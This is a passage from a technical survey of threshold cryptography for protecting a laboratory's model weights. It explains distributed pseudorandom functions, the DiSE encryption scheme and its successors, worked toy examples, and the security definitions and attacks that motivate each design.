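The most serious objection is that one flaw can defeat the module, the quorum and the log together. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that researchers extracted every secret from a module validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 3. The maker has since fixed the flaws, but the case shows that a certificate does not guarantee a secure device.

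In a more recent test, penetration testers with physical access broke into the outer appliance around an nShield module but did not reach the embedded module or its keys, according to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025*. Entrust says a software update closes the route they used. This is the maker's own account, but it fits the design's purpose of protecting keys even when the computer around them is compromised.

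Defenders of the single module can also reply that threshold schemes run on software too, so one bug may compromise all five custodians if they use the same program on the same operating system. The threshold protects the laboratory fully only if the custodians fail independently, which requires separate administrators and, ideally, different software on each server. These measures add back some of the running costs that ordinary servers were supposed to save.

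## Distributed pseudorandom functions: deriving a key that no custodian can compute alone

A distributed pseudorandom function (DPRF) splits the key of a pseudorandom function among several custodians, so that at least t of them are needed to compute any output. The laboratory's client sends a label, such as a file's name, to three of the five custodians. Each returns a partial value, and the client combines the three into a string that can serve as the file's data key. No custodian holds the function's whole key, as a hardware module would.

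*Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs* (Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, 1999) introduced the idea mainly for key distribution centers, the servers that give two or more parties a common key. The paper also proposed it for files that must stay encrypted for many years. The custodians then store only their shares, however many files they protect.

### Three algorithms and three promises

Ebrahimi, in *Security Strengthening of Threshold Symmetric Schemes*, restates the definition that DiSE uses. A DPRF consists of three algorithms:

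- Setup produces a secret key for each custodian and some public parameters.
- Eval takes one custodian's key and an input x, and returns a partial value.
- Combine takes partial values from at least t custodians and returns F(x), or reports failure.

The custodians do not communicate with one another during an evaluation. Naor and colleagues require a single round of messages, and the client's query to one custodian may not depend on which others it asks, so if custodian 3 crashes, the client can ask custodian 4 instead. Each custodian checks that the client is entitled to the output before replying. The reply travels over a private connection because an eavesdropper with three partial values could also combine them.

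Consistency means that every group of t honest custodians gives the same F(x). Without it, the laboratory might encrypt a file with the help of custodians 1, 2 and 3 and find that 1, 4 and 5 could not open it.

Cryptographers define pseudorandomness with a game. An attacker corrupts fewer than t custodians, learns their keys, and asks the honest custodians for partial values on any inputs. The attacker then names a challenge input, on which it must not collect enough honest replies to compute the output, and receives either the true output or a random string. The DPRF is pseudorandom if no efficient attacker can distinguish the two noticeably better than by guessing. In a three-of-five scheme, an attacker who controls two custodians is allowed no honest replies on the challenge input, and an attacker who controls one custodian is allowed one.

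Correctness means that even if t − 1 custodians lie, the client gets either the true output or an error. Le Mouël and colleagues call a DPRF secure if it is pseudorandom and strongly secure if it is also correct. A false output does the most damage during encryption, because the client would encrypt the weight file under a key that no group of custodians can derive again, erase the key, and discover the loss years later.

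Ebrahimi argues that the pseudorandomness game is too weak because it tests only one output. A stricter definition requires the function and the honest custodians' partial values to look random together. Ebrahimi separates the two definitions with a contrived scheme whose setup publishes a commitment to one output, which any t partial values can open. The scheme passes the game but fails the stricter definition, because an attacker can ask for the full output first and check it against the commitment afterwards, and a random output would fail that check. The construction from an ordinary PRF, described next, meets the stricter definition, so the criticism does not affect it.

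### A DPRF made of ordinary AES keys

A custodian cannot usefully evaluate AES under a share of a key. The first construction instead gives custodians overlapping sets of whole keys. For every set of t − 1 custodians, the dealer creates an independent key and gives it to every custodian outside that set. The output is the XOR of the PRF values under all the keys.

With three of five there are ten pairs of custodians, and therefore ten keys. Writing K₁₂ for the key withheld from custodians 1 and 2,

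F(x) = AES(K₁₂, x) ⊕ AES(K₁₃, x) ⊕ … ⊕ AES(K₄₅, x)

Each custodian belongs to four of the pairs and holds the keys for the other six, as with the padlocks on Shamir's cabinet. Custodians 1 and 2 together can compute nine of the ten terms. The tenth, AES(K₁₂, x), looks random to them, so the total does too. Any third custodian has K₁₂ and can compute the missing term.

To derive a key from custodians 1, 2 and 3:

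1. The client sends each of them the label and the list of who is taking part.
2. A public rule assigns each key to the lowest-numbered participant who holds it. Custodian 1 handles six keys, custodian 2 handles K₁₃, K₁₄ and K₁₅, and custodian 3 handles K₁₂.
3. Each custodian computes its assigned AES values, XORs them together and returns the resulting 16 bytes.
4. The client XORs the three strings.

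A 256-bit data key takes two such outputs, because an AES block has 128 bits. The assignment in step 2 saves traffic, but it makes each query depend on which custodians take part, so if one crashes, the client must start again with a new group. Naor and colleagues present the assignment as optional. Without it, each custodian sends all its values and the client discards the duplicates.

The weakness of this construction is the number of keys, C(n, t − 1) in total.

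| Threshold | Keys in total | Keys per custodian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 of 7 | 35 | 20 |
| 6 of 12 | 792 | 462 |
| 12 of 24 | 2,496,144 | 1,352,078 |

For 12 of 24, each custodian would store 43 megabytes of AES-256 keys, which is tolerable, but each output would take 2.5 million PRF evaluations, or about 208,000 per participant if they share the work evenly. (Naor and colleagues give an example with 50 servers and a threshold of four. It needs 19,600 keys, and by their formula each server holds 18,424 of them, not the 4,606 they print.)

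Micali and Sidney had already proved a lower bound on the number of keys in schemes of this type, and for an exact threshold the construction meets it, so no other choice of sets would require fewer keys. The bound drops steeply if the laboratory accepts a gap between the number of custodians who must learn nothing and the number needed to compute. If any 11 of the 24 custodians must learn nothing but 18 may be needed to compute, the bound is 202 keys, and their argument shows that a scheme with about 3,000 keys exists.

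The construction is fast for small groups. Agrawal and colleagues report that the version of DiSE that uses only symmetric primitives can perform up to a million encryptions or decryptions per second, or alternatively achieve a latency below a millisecond with up to 18 parties.

Naor and colleagues also describe a DPRF that is secure without any computational assumption, as long as no attacker sees more than a fixed number of outputs. It extends Shamir's scheme to a polynomial P(x, y) in two variables. Custodian i holds the one-variable polynomial P(i, y). The data key for file number m is P(0, m), which the client interpolates from three custodians' values P(i, m). If P has degree ℓ − 1 in y, an attacker needs ℓ data keys before learning anything about the next one. With ℓ at one million and 256-bit keys, each custodian stores 32 megabytes. A laboratory with a few thousand files could stay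 under that limit indefinitely, though the security of its files would still depend on AES.

### Putting Shamir shares in the exponent

The second construction keeps one short share per custodian, whatever the threshold. It relies on the algebra of exponents that made threshold public-key schemes easy to build:

F(x) = H(x)ˢ

Here H is a hash function that maps labels to elements of a suitable group, and s is a secret that the custodians hold as Shamir shares. For a label x, custodian i returns H(x) raised to its share sᵢ. The client raises each reply to that custodian's Lagrange weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, and the weighted shares sum to s, so the client obtains H(x)ˢ without anyone seeing s.

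Suppose the file's label hashes to 64. Modulo 103, the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps, so their exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The secret 11 and the shares 2, 3 and 14 from the earlier example modulo 17 therefore work here too.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Partial value (64 to the share, mod 103) | 79 | 9 | 23 |

The weights for these three custodians are 3, −3 and 1. The client computes 79³ · 9⁻³ · 23 ≡ 81 · 13 · 23 ≡ 14 (mod 103). This equals 64¹¹ modulo 103, although no machine computed 11. Custodians 1, 4 and 5 have shares 2, 1 and 15 and weights 13, 4 and 1. They return 79, 64 and 30, and 79¹³ · 64⁴ · 30 is also 14 modulo 103.

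Anyone could find 11 in this toy group by listing 17 powers. A real deployment uses a group with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, typically on an elliptic curve, and the client hashes the result to get a uniform 256-bit data key. Each custodian performs one exponentiation and the client performs t. With a 12-of-24 threshold, each custodian stores 32 bytes instead of 43 megabytes.

### What the exponent version assumes

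Security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption. Under DDH, if g generates a group and a and b are random exponents, nobody who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can efficiently distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random group element.

Every hash value H(x) equals gᵇ for some b that nobody knows, so the DPRF's output F(x) is gˢᵇ. Naor and colleagues show that anyone who could distinguish this output from a random element could also break DDH. Their proof uses a simulator that receives gˢ, gᵇ and a third element that is either gˢᵇ or random. For the attacker's ordinary queries, the simulator supplies hash values of the form gʳ, choosing r itself so that it can compute the answer as (gˢ)ʳ without knowing s. It then gives the attacker gᵇ as the challenge hash value and the third element as the supposed output. If the attacker can tell whether that output is genuine, the simulator can tell whether the third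 element is gˢᵇ. To account for the two corrupt custodians, the simulator picks their shares at random and computes the other custodians' replies by interpolating in the exponent.

The proof also needs the hash. Without it, the function would be x ↦ xˢ, which preserves multiplication. A client that knew that 64 maps to 14 could square both numbers and conclude that 79 maps to 14² = 93 modulo 103, without asking any custodian. Hashing the label first removes such relations between inputs. The proof relies on the random-oracle model, which treats the hash as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can analyse. No real hash function is a random oracle, so the proof is strong evidence of security rather than a guarantee. Cryptographers accept the same idealisation in many deployed schemes.

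The hash H must map each label to a group element without revealing that element's exponent. If a programmer instead hashes the label x to a number e and defines H(x) as gᵉ, then F(x) equals (gˢ)ᵉ. Some versions make gˢ public, and in those versions anyone can compute every data key.

### Proving that a partial value is right

If custodian 3 returns 30 instead of 23, the client gets a wrong key and no warning. In the exponent version, custodians can attach a proof to each reply. Naor and colleagues suggested publishing g raised to each share and proving each reply against that value. Le Mouël and colleagues describe DiSE's version, in which setup publishes a Pedersen commitment γᵢ = g^sᵢ · h^rᵢ to each share. Here rᵢ is a random number that the custodian keeps with its share, and nobody may know which power of g gives h. The custodian must show that the exponent in its reply zᵢ is the same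 as the share inside γᵢ. The method follows a protocol by Chaum and Pedersen:

1. The custodian picks random numbers a and b and computes A = H(x)ᵃ and B = gᵃ · hᵇ.
2. It hashes A, B, zᵢ and the public values into a number c, the challenge.
3. It sends zᵢ, A and B together with u = a + c·sᵢ and v = b + c·rᵢ.
4. The client recomputes c and checks that H(x)ᵘ = A · zᵢᶜ and that gᵘ · hᵛ = B · γᵢᶜ.

Suppose custodian 3 has share 14 and replies with 23. With a = 4 and c = 3, A = 64⁴ = 61 and u = 4 + 3·14 = 46, which is 12 modulo 17. The client computes 64¹² = 72 and 61 · 23³ = 72, so the two sides match. If the custodian had sent 30, the second side would have been 61 · 30³ = 30, and the client would have rejected the reply.

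The random values a and b hide the share, since u and v alone could come from any share. A dishonest custodian can satisfy both checks for at most one value of c, and the hash fixes c only after the custodian has committed to A, B and the false reply. Guessing c in advance would succeed too often with 17 possible challenges, but effectively never succeeds with 2²⁵⁶.

In this form, each custodian performs four exponentiations instead of one. The client performs five more per custodian, so its total for a three-custodian evaluation rises from 3 to 18. On a 256-bit curve, each reply grows from 33 bytes to 163. One exponentiation takes well under a millisecond, so a laboratory that opens a file twice a year would not notice the extra work. For a payment company, the proofs are a serious burden, and they largely explain the estimate of a few hundred operations a second for the version of DiSE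 that withstands malicious custodians.

A failed proof also identifies the custodian that sent a false response, so the client can ask another one. If two of the five custodians are malicious, the three honest ones are always enough to derive the key.

The AES version has no such proof, but a client can compare values from custodians that hold the same key. In a three-of-five scheme, three custodians hold each key and at most two of them can be malicious, so a client that asks all five and compares their values will detect any false one. It cannot always tell who lied, because two malicious holders can outvote one honest holder. Guaranteeing an honest majority for every key requires seven custodians with the same threshold of three. Le Mouël and colleagues note that this approach does not scale, because the number of keys grows exponentially with the threshold.

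### Rounding, and why quantum computers make it necessary

A large quantum computer could compute exponents in these groups. In the exponent version, a client with such a computer that had legitimately derived one data key could compute s from H(x) and H(x)ˢ, then derive the key to every file in the archive. This is a strong reason not to use that version for weights that must stay secret for decades. The AES version has no known weakness of this kind, so a laboratory with five custodians can use ten AES-256 keys. Larger sets of custodians need a function that has suitable algebraic structure and also resists quantum attack.

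Researchers have built such functions from lattice problems. *NFSA* (2026), a protocol for adding up many users' private data, gives the simplest one:

F(x) = ⌊⟨H(x), k⟩⌋ₚ

The hash turns the label into a list of numbers modulo q, and the key k is another list of the same length. The function multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products modulo q, and rounds the sum down to a coarser scale of p values. Without the rounding, a client that had seen enough outputs could solve linear equations for k, as an attacker could against a linear AES. Under the learning with rounding (LWR) assumption, rounding discards enough information to prevent this, and the outputs look like rounded random numbers.

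The sum before rounding is linear in k, so each custodian can compute it with a share of k and the client can add the results. But rounding does not preserve addition. Suppose q is 10,000, the output is the leading digit, and three custodians whose shares add up to k compute 1,734, 2,618 and 1,905. The total is 6,257, so the correct output is 6. If each custodian sends only the leading digit, the client adds 1 + 2 + 1 and gets 4. According to *NFSA*, the error grows linearly with the number of values added.

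Rounding twice fixes this. The custodians drop only the last digit and send 173, 261 and 190. The client adds them to get 624, then drops two more digits to get the right answer, 6. This fails only when the exact total is near a rounding boundary. If the third value were 1,649, the exact total would be 6,001, but the client would add 173 + 261 + 164 = 598 and get 5. With real parameters, the intermediate scale is so much finer than the final one that such failures are rare. A client can also guard against them when it first encrypts a file by checking that different groups of custodians derive the same key.

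Shamir's scheme amplifies the error, because the client multiplies each partial value, including its rounding error, by a Lagrange weight. The weights for custodians 1, 4 and 5 are 5/3, −5/3 and 1, but modular arithmetic turns the fractions into large whole numbers, which would make a small error large enough to overwhelm the output.

One solution is to replace Shamir's scheme with plain addition, splitting k separately for each possible group of t custodians. Each evaluation then takes one inner product per custodian, but storage again becomes very large. Each share is a long list of numbers, and a custodian keeps one share for every group it belongs to, which means six shares in a three-of-five scheme and 1,352,078 in a 12-of-24 scheme.

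In *Pilvi*, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) keep Shamir's scheme and choose the points at which the dealer evaluates the polynomial so that the weights stay manageable. Their main result is a threshold public-key scheme, but they show that the same technique gives DPRFs. The modulus can be fairly small if the designer fixes the maximum number of queries in advance. For the public-key scheme, they suggest parameters for up to 32 parties, with a threshold of about half, and up to 2⁶⁰ partial decryptions. At a million a second, reaching that limit would take more than 36,000 years. In January 2026 they corrected their remarks on this limit, including those on DPRFs, so an implementer should work from the revised version.

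### Exact rounding by a joint computation

*LaKey* (Geihs and Montgomery, 2024) avoids approximation. Its servers use secure multi-party computation to round a total that none of them sees. The output is exact, and the scheme works with any standard form of secret sharing, but the servers must exchange messages during every evaluation, which the other DPRFs do not require.

Their target is a service that holds signing keys for millions of customers. The servers hold shares of a single master key and derive each customer's key from the customer's identity when needed. The derived key stays in shares, so the servers can sign with it without any machine holding the whole key. The exponent version cannot do this because its output is revealed to whoever combines the partial values.

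Since the servers may be on different continents, the number of message rounds matters most. Geihs and Montgomery report around 100 rounds for earlier suitable functions and 8 for their own, with parameters chosen for 128-bit security, or as few as 5 under newer and less tested assumptions. If one round takes 50 milliseconds, going from 100 rounds to 8 cuts an evaluation from 5 seconds to 0.4, though the servers send more data in total. The tests used three servers, of which one could be corrupt, so they are weak evidence of how the functions would perform with 24.

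Geihs and Montgomery explain that a single LWR output cannot safely be as large as a signing key, because LWR becomes less secure as the rounded output gets finer. Their servers therefore compute many small outputs for each key and join them into one large number.

The laboratory has little use for keys that stay in shares, because its client needs the data key itself to decrypt a terabyte at full speed. A DPRF with a single round of replies is simpler for this purpose.

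### Attackers who choose their targets as they go

The original security proofs assume static corruption, in which the attacker chooses which custodians to compromise at the start, knowing only the public parameters. A real intruder watches the system first and attacks whichever server looks weakest. Mukherjee points out that DiSE's analysis covers only the static case, and extends its definitions to adaptive corruption, in which the attacker can choose another custodian to compromise at any time, based on everything seen so far.

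The difficulty is in the proof, and it does not mean that an adaptive attacker can break the older schemes. In the DDH argument, the simulator has the shares of the two corrupt custodians because it chose them, but for the others it has only g raised to the share. If the attacker later breaks into custodian 4, the simulator cannot supply that custodian's share, so the proof fails.

The simulator could guess at the start which custodians the attacker will corrupt. With three of five there are only ten possible pairs, so the static proof still limits an adaptive attacker's advantage to about ten times a static attacker's. That is a loss of between three and four of the scheme's 128 bits of security. With 12 of 24 the loss is about 21 bits. With 50 of 100 there are about 10²⁹ possible sets, and the loss of 96 bits makes the proof nearly worthless. The laboratory can therefore ignore the difference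 between static and adaptive attackers, but a large consortium should not.

Mukherjee gave the first efficient construction for DiSE that needs no such guess. It combines the exponent version with techniques from an adaptively secure threshold signature scheme, and its proof uses the same DDH assumption and random-oracle model. Mukherjee also supplies a matching proof of correct evaluation, so the scheme is secure even when custodians return false results and the attacker chooses whom to corrupt during the attack. Das, Ren and Yang observe in 2026 that many practical threshold decryption schemes, like the older DPRFs, still have proofs only against static attackers.

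A quantum computer could break Mukherjee's scheme, as it could any scheme that depends on hidden exponents. Le Mouël and colleagues mention an earlier version of DiSE based on learning with rounding, but its proof uses the ordinary random-oracle model, in which the attacker queries the hash on one input at a time. A quantum attacker could query it on a superposition of many inputs.

*EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) combines the two lines of work. Its DPRF uses Module-LWR, a structured form of learning with rounding that replaces single numbers with short polynomials and so handles many entries at once. The paper proves the DPRF secure against adaptive corruption even when the attacker can make quantum queries to the hash. The work needed to encrypt or decrypt grows linearly with the number of parties, whereas earlier adaptively secure versions of DiSE were either open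 to quantum attack or required exponential work. A prototype processed more encryptions and decryptions per second than every earlier version of DiSE, including those that rely on exponentiation. However, these measurements come from the prototype's designers, and Module-LWR has had less scrutiny than AES, so the ten AES keys remain the more conservative choice for five custodians.

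## Encrypting with a distributed pseudorandom function: DiSE and its repairs

A DPRF gives the client a key for whatever label the client chooses. Using a file's name as the label causes two problems. If the laboratory saves retrained weights under the old name, the custodians return the old key, and a client that restarts its counter encrypts both versions with the same keystream. A dishonest client can also request the key once and then encrypt any number of files under that name. In DiSE, Agrawal and colleagues avoid both problems by computing the label from the message.

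DiSE is meant for systems that depend on long-term symmetric master keys, which organisations commonly leave unprotected. With DiSE, no machine assembles such a key to encrypt or decrypt. A client gets a key for one message only, and it needs the custodians' help both to encrypt and to decrypt. Because encryption requires their help, an intruder who breaks into the storage and can overwrite the weight file still cannot make a replacement that decrypts properly. The drawback is that the laboratory cannot encrypt anything when fewer than three custodians are reachable, whereas a client with a public key can encrypt offline.

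### The algorithm

Client j encrypts a message m as follows, using a hash function H and a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short key into a long random-looking stream. The symbol ‖ joins two strings.

1. The client picks a random string r and computes the commitment α = H(r‖m).
2. It sends α to three custodians over authenticated connections.
3. Each custodian puts the client's identity in front of the commitment, computes its partial value of the DPRF on j‖α, and returns it.
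4. The client combines the three partial values into w = F(j‖α).
5. It computes e = G(w) ⊕ (m‖r).
6. It stores (j, α, e) and erases m, r and w.

Decryption runs the same machinery again.

1. A client sends j and α to any three custodians.
2. It combines their replies into w and computes e ⊕ G(w), which gives m‖r.
3. It recomputes H(r‖m). If the result equals α, it outputs m, and otherwise it reports an error.

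One client can decrypt what another encrypted, so the custodians must decide who may read what. In the definitions as Ebrahimi restates them, the client is one of the n parties and has a share, so in a three-of-five scheme it needs help from only two others. The laboratory's client has no share, so it must ask three custodians.

G can be AES in counter mode with w as the key, so the client can mask a terabyte at ordinary AES speed. Whatever the size of the file, the custodians handle only the commitment, which is 32 bytes if H is SHA-256. If r is also 32 bytes, the ciphertext is longer than the message by 64 bytes plus a few for the identity.

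A two-byte example shows how the final check detects tampering. Let the message be the byte 41 (in hexadecimal) and r the byte B7, and suppose that G stretches w into 9D 26. The client stores 41 ⊕ 9D = DC and B7 ⊕ 26 = 91. If an intruder changes DC to DD, decryption gives the message 40 and the same r. Plain counter mode would return 40 without detecting the change. In DiSE, the client computes H(B7‖40) and rejects the file because the result differs from α.

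### What each part prevents

If the client used a random label x instead of a commitment, obtained w = F(x), and stored x beside G(w) ⊕ m, the message would be just as secret. But the client could encrypt any number of messages after one reply from the custodians, by masking each with the same w. An outsider who knew m could also forge a ciphertext without contacting the custodians, by XORing m with G(w) ⊕ m to recover G(w) and using it to mask a different message of the same length.

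The commitment blocks both routes. A different message has a different α, so it needs a different w, which only the custodians can supply. To reuse an old w, a cheater would have to find another pair of r and m with the same hash, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible.

Binding also removes the danger of repeating an initialization vector, which makes GCM fragile, because DiSE has no such vector and each commitment leads to its own key. Even if a faulty random number generator returned the same r every time, two different messages would still get different commitments and unrelated streams.

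A constant r would also let a thief test guesses about the message. The custodians and anyone who copies the ciphertext can see the commitment α, so it must not reveal the message. If α were simply H(m), a thief could hash every published model to find out whether the laboratory's file was one of them, or hash every plausible amount to read a payment record. A random r prevents this as long as the thief does not know it, so the client masks r along with the message instead of storing it in the open.

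The identity j stops an attacker from decrypting by pretending to encrypt. Without it, someone who had copied a ciphertext could send its α to the custodians as if for a new message and get back the pieces of w. An attacker registered as client k instead gets F(k‖α), which has no useful relation to F(j‖α). This works only if the custodians take the identity from the authenticated connection, since an attacker could write j in the request itself.

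### What DiSE promises

Agrawal and colleagues define three properties, each for an attacker who controls fewer than t parties.

Message privacy means that the attacker cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. In the game that defines it, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, an honest client encrypts one of them, and the attacker sees the ciphertext. Some of the custodians who help the client encrypt may be corrupt. The attacker may also run its own encryptions and make honest clients decrypt ciphertexts, but it does not see the decrypted messages.

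Correctness concerns custodians who misbehave during encryption. If custodian 3 returns a false partial value, the client masks the weights with the wrong stream and stores the result. When an honest group later helps to decrypt it, the client gets the right w, but the unmasked data is garbage and does not match the commitment. An archive that kept no other copy may then lose the weights. Ordinary correctness allows this outcome because it requires only that the client recover either the original message or an error, never a different message.

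Strong correctness adds that if encryption finished without an error, honest custodians can always recover the message. The client therefore has to detect false values during encryption, which the commitment cannot help with. DiSE instead uses the exponent version of the DPRF, in which each custodian proves that its reply is correct. Agrawal, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *ParaDiSE*, a successor that shares three of DiSE's four designers, that the version built from AES keys does not guarantee a well-formed ciphertext when some parties are malicious. A trial decryption before deleting the original is sensible but can miss a false value, because any two groups of three among five custodians share at least one member, who could give the same false value both times. Asking all five and comparing their values is safer.

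Authenticity limits how many valid ciphertexts an attacker can create. In the usual definition for a single key, a referee lists every ciphertext it produces, and the attacker wins by presenting a valid one that is not on the list. A referee cannot keep that list for DiSE because the client finishes encrypting in private. When a corrupt client asks for help, the honest custodians see a commitment but not the ciphertext that the client builds from their replies, and they do not learn whether it builds one.

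Agrawal and colleagues count instead. If the attacker controls c custodians, it needs t − c honest replies to complete one evaluation of the DPRF. After h honest replies it can therefore have completed at most h/(t − c) evaluations, rounded down. It wins the game if it presents one more valid ciphertext than that. Suppose the honest custodians have sent ten replies to an attacker's client in a three-of-five scheme:

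| Custodians the attacker controls | Honest replies needed per ciphertext | Ciphertexts the attacker can make |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |

In these three cases, an attacker who presents four, six or eleven valid ciphertexts, respectively, has forged at least one. Decryption requests must be counted too, because a custodian performs the same computation for encryption and decryption. Ebrahimi notes that cryptographers had used the same idea against quantum attackers, who can query a function on many inputs in superposition, which leaves no list of queries to check.

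The count would be meaningless without the commitment. With random labels, one completed evaluation would yield as many valid ciphertexts as the attacker wanted.

The commitment hides the message from the custodians too, so their "consent to encrypt" means only that client j may encrypt a message they cannot see. If an intruder takes over the machine that normally encrypts the laboratory's weights, the custodians will help the intruder encrypt a sabotaged model.

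### Speed

DiSE's headline figures of a million operations a second and sub-millisecond latency are both for the symmetric-only version, but they come from separate measurements, so no one should expect both at once. *ParaDiSE* measures DiSE again alongside two new schemes and describes the test conditions. All the parties ran on one laptop with an Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, using one thread each. They communicated through the laptop's own network interface, with a latency of 0.1 milliseconds. To measure throughput, one client kept ten batches in progress at a time, each containing 128 encryptions of 32-byte messages.

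With a two-of-three threshold, the new symmetric scheme reached 778,000 encryptions a second, and the new scheme that withstands malicious custodians reached 346. Both ran at about 0.7 times the speed of their DiSE counterparts, which implies roughly 1.1 million a second for DiSE with AES keys and 490 for DiSE with exponents and proofs. In both the new schemes and DiSE, strong correctness slows encryption by a factor of more than 2,000.

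Network delay would change these numbers a good deal. On the laptop, a single encryption with AES keys took 0.1 milliseconds, which is just the time the messages took to travel. If the custodians were in different cities and a round trip took 40 milliseconds, every encryption would take at least 40 milliseconds. A client with 1,280 requests in progress could then complete at most 32,000 a second, even with faster machines. The exponent version would slow down much less under load, because computation already limits it to a few hundred a second.

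A million messages of 32 bytes is only 32 megabytes. For large files, the number of messages matters more than their size. If the laboratory encrypted each of its 953,675 one-mebibyte pieces as a separate DiSE message, the custodians' part would take about a second with AES keys and a little over half an hour with exponents and proofs, at the laptop's rates. Dey and colleagues describe a 2021 successor to DiSE that lets a client encrypt many records after a single interaction, but clients must still decrypt each record individually. Treating the whole weight file as one message also needs only one interaction, but then the client cannot trust any of it before processing the full terabyte. The laboratory can avoid this choice by using DiSE to encrypt only a data key.

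### Encrypting before contacting the custodians

With DiSE, the client must read a long message twice or keep it all in memory. It has to hash the whole message to compute α, then use α to request w, before it can start masking. At one gigabyte per second, each pass over the weight file takes about 17 minutes, so the two passes take about 33. If the data arrives only once, as in a live backup stream, the client has to save everything unencrypted until the stream ends.

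In *DiAE*, Duc, Müller and Vizár (2022) reverse the order. Their scheme uses encryptment, which encrypts a message and commits to it in a single step. Ebrahimi outlines the client's steps as follows.

1. It picks a random key k and runs encryptment on its identity j and the message m. This gives a ciphertext c and a short tag that commits to the message.
2. It sends the tag to the custodians and combines their replies into y = F(j‖tag).
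3. It derives a mask from y and XORs it with k.
4. It stores j, c, the tag and the masked key.

The client can encrypt the file as it reads it and contact the custodians at the end. It needs to keep only a buffer in memory, and the custodians' answer masks a short key instead of a terabyte. Decryption needs only one pass under either scheme, because the client already has the label to send to the custodians.

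Encrypting first goes back to Naor, Pinkas and Reingold's 1999 paper, in which the client encrypts m under a random key, uses the ciphertext as the label, and masks the key with the DPRF's output. This scheme protects privacy but does not limit the number of valid ciphertexts. A client that has learned the output for one ciphertext can replace the masked key with another, so that the same ciphertext decrypts under a different key to a different message. Most such messages will be gibberish, but neither standard ciphers nor GCM prevent a dishonest client from building a ciphertext that makes sense under two keys. Encryptment does, because its tag commits to only one message.

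*DiAE* also reports mistakes in DiSE's instantiations that prevented the proposed implementations from delivering strong correctness. Le Mouël and colleagues built the fixes into their own code. The abstract construction is unaffected. Implementing a sound construction incorrectly is a common failure in cryptography, and the exponent version can go wrong in several places. For example, its proofs fail if a custodian knows which power of g gives h. Such a custodian could open its published commitment to a false share, prove that its wrong answer was right, and ruin the file while all the client's checks passed. An implementer should therefore derive h by hashing a public phrase, and never accept it from one of the parties.

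CSEM's *Securing Embedded Firmware Update* (2023) describes a practical system related to this kind of threshold encryption. The system encrypts software updates for small devices, and a device needs auxiliary information from its peers before it can decrypt an update. CSEM, a Swiss research centre, suggests the system for drone fleets, among other uses, and cites a thesis by Müller, one of the designers of DiAE.

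### Telling encryption from decryption

A custodian in DiSE returns the same partial value whether a client wants to encrypt or decrypt. *ParaDiSE* lists this among the weaknesses of earlier work. It matters to any organisation that wants different rules for the two operations, such as the laboratory, which might let its training servers encrypt freely but require human approval for each decryption.

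Such a rule can be bypassed in both directions. In a decryption request, the client supplies both the identity j and the commitment. A client that may only decrypt can therefore pick a new message, compute its commitment, and ask for help "decrypting" a ciphertext that does not exist yet. It can then use the resulting w to build that ciphertext under any other client's identity. In the other direction, a client can open its own files with encryption requests, although the identity in the label prevents it from opening other clients' files. An intruder on the server that encrypted the weights last year could send the stored α as if for a new message and recover w, and the custodians would log the request as a routine encryption.

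Mukherjee, Agrawal and colleagues, who worked at Visa and designed *ParaDiSE*, wrote the patent *Distributed symmetric encryption* (2022) to address a problem with logging. They warn that a client can claim to encrypt while it secretly decrypts. They add a threshold signature, which t custodians must cooperate to produce and anyone with the verification key can check. During encryption, each custodian returns its partial value and a partial signature on the commitment. The client combines the partial signatures into a full signature and stores it with the ciphertext. To decrypt, a client must present this signature. The custodians verify it before they reply, and record the request as a decryption.

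The signature proves that custodians approved this commitment for encryption at some point, so a client can no longer pass off a new message as an old one. It does not by itself stop the intruder who resubmits last year's α as a new encryption. To prevent that, custodians can keep a list of the commitments they have approved and refuse repeats. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 helped the first time, only 4 and 5 have no record of it, and the intruder needs three replies. An attacker who controls custodian 1 could still get replies from 1, 4 and 5, so the custodians should share their lists. A list of a million 32-byte commitments takes 32 megabytes.

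*ParaDiSE* gives stronger security definitions for schemes with this separation. They cover a fully malicious setting, in which corrupt parties may depart from the protocol in any way, and they treat secrecy and integrity together instead of as separate games. According to the paper, the earlier definitions could admit insecure schemes. The paper also gives concrete security bounds, from which a laboratory can calculate how much security it loses by going from five custodians to fifty. It cannot calculate this from a proof that only shows an attacker's advantage is "negligible".

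The extra protection adds little overhead for small groups. The 30% loss of speed in the laptop tests applies when the threshold t is close to two or to n, the number of parties. The symmetric scheme performs worst with many parties and a threshold near half of them, because its traffic grows with the number of possible groups of t parties. There are ten such groups when the threshold is three of five parties, and 2.7 million when it is 12 of 24. DiSE's traffic grows only in proportion to t.

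### Attackers who can request decryptions

In the message privacy game, an attacker may start encryptions from a machine it controls, but it may not start decryptions, and it never sees what honest clients decrypt. Ebrahimi finds these limits unrealistic. Someone who had broken into one of the laboratory's clients would ask for decryptions straight away. Ebrahimi therefore adapts a stricter definition that is standard for ordinary encryption, security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker may decrypt anything except the one ciphertext it is trying to read.

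DiSE fails this test. Suppose the custodians will not help to decrypt (j, α, e):

1. The attacker flips one bit of e and requests the decryption of the altered ciphertext (j, α, e′).
2. The custodians are willing to help, because this is a different ciphertext.
3. Their replies combine into w = F(j‖α), which does not depend on e′.
4. The attacker uses w to unmask the original e.

The same trick works against DiAE and the 1999 scheme.

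How much this matters depends on how the custodians decide whether to approve a request. In DiSE they receive only j and α, never e. A custodian that blocks a file by its commitment will therefore also refuse a request for the altered ciphertext, and the attack fails. The attack can succeed when custodians approve requests based on something that α does not commit to. If a client sends three custodians a request labelled "quarterly report" with the commitment of the weight file, they cannot see the mismatch from 32 random-looking bytes. The laboratory should keep a register of which commitment belongs to which file, and the custodians should check each request against it. The weakness is then tolerable, because the custodians know which file's key they are releasing.

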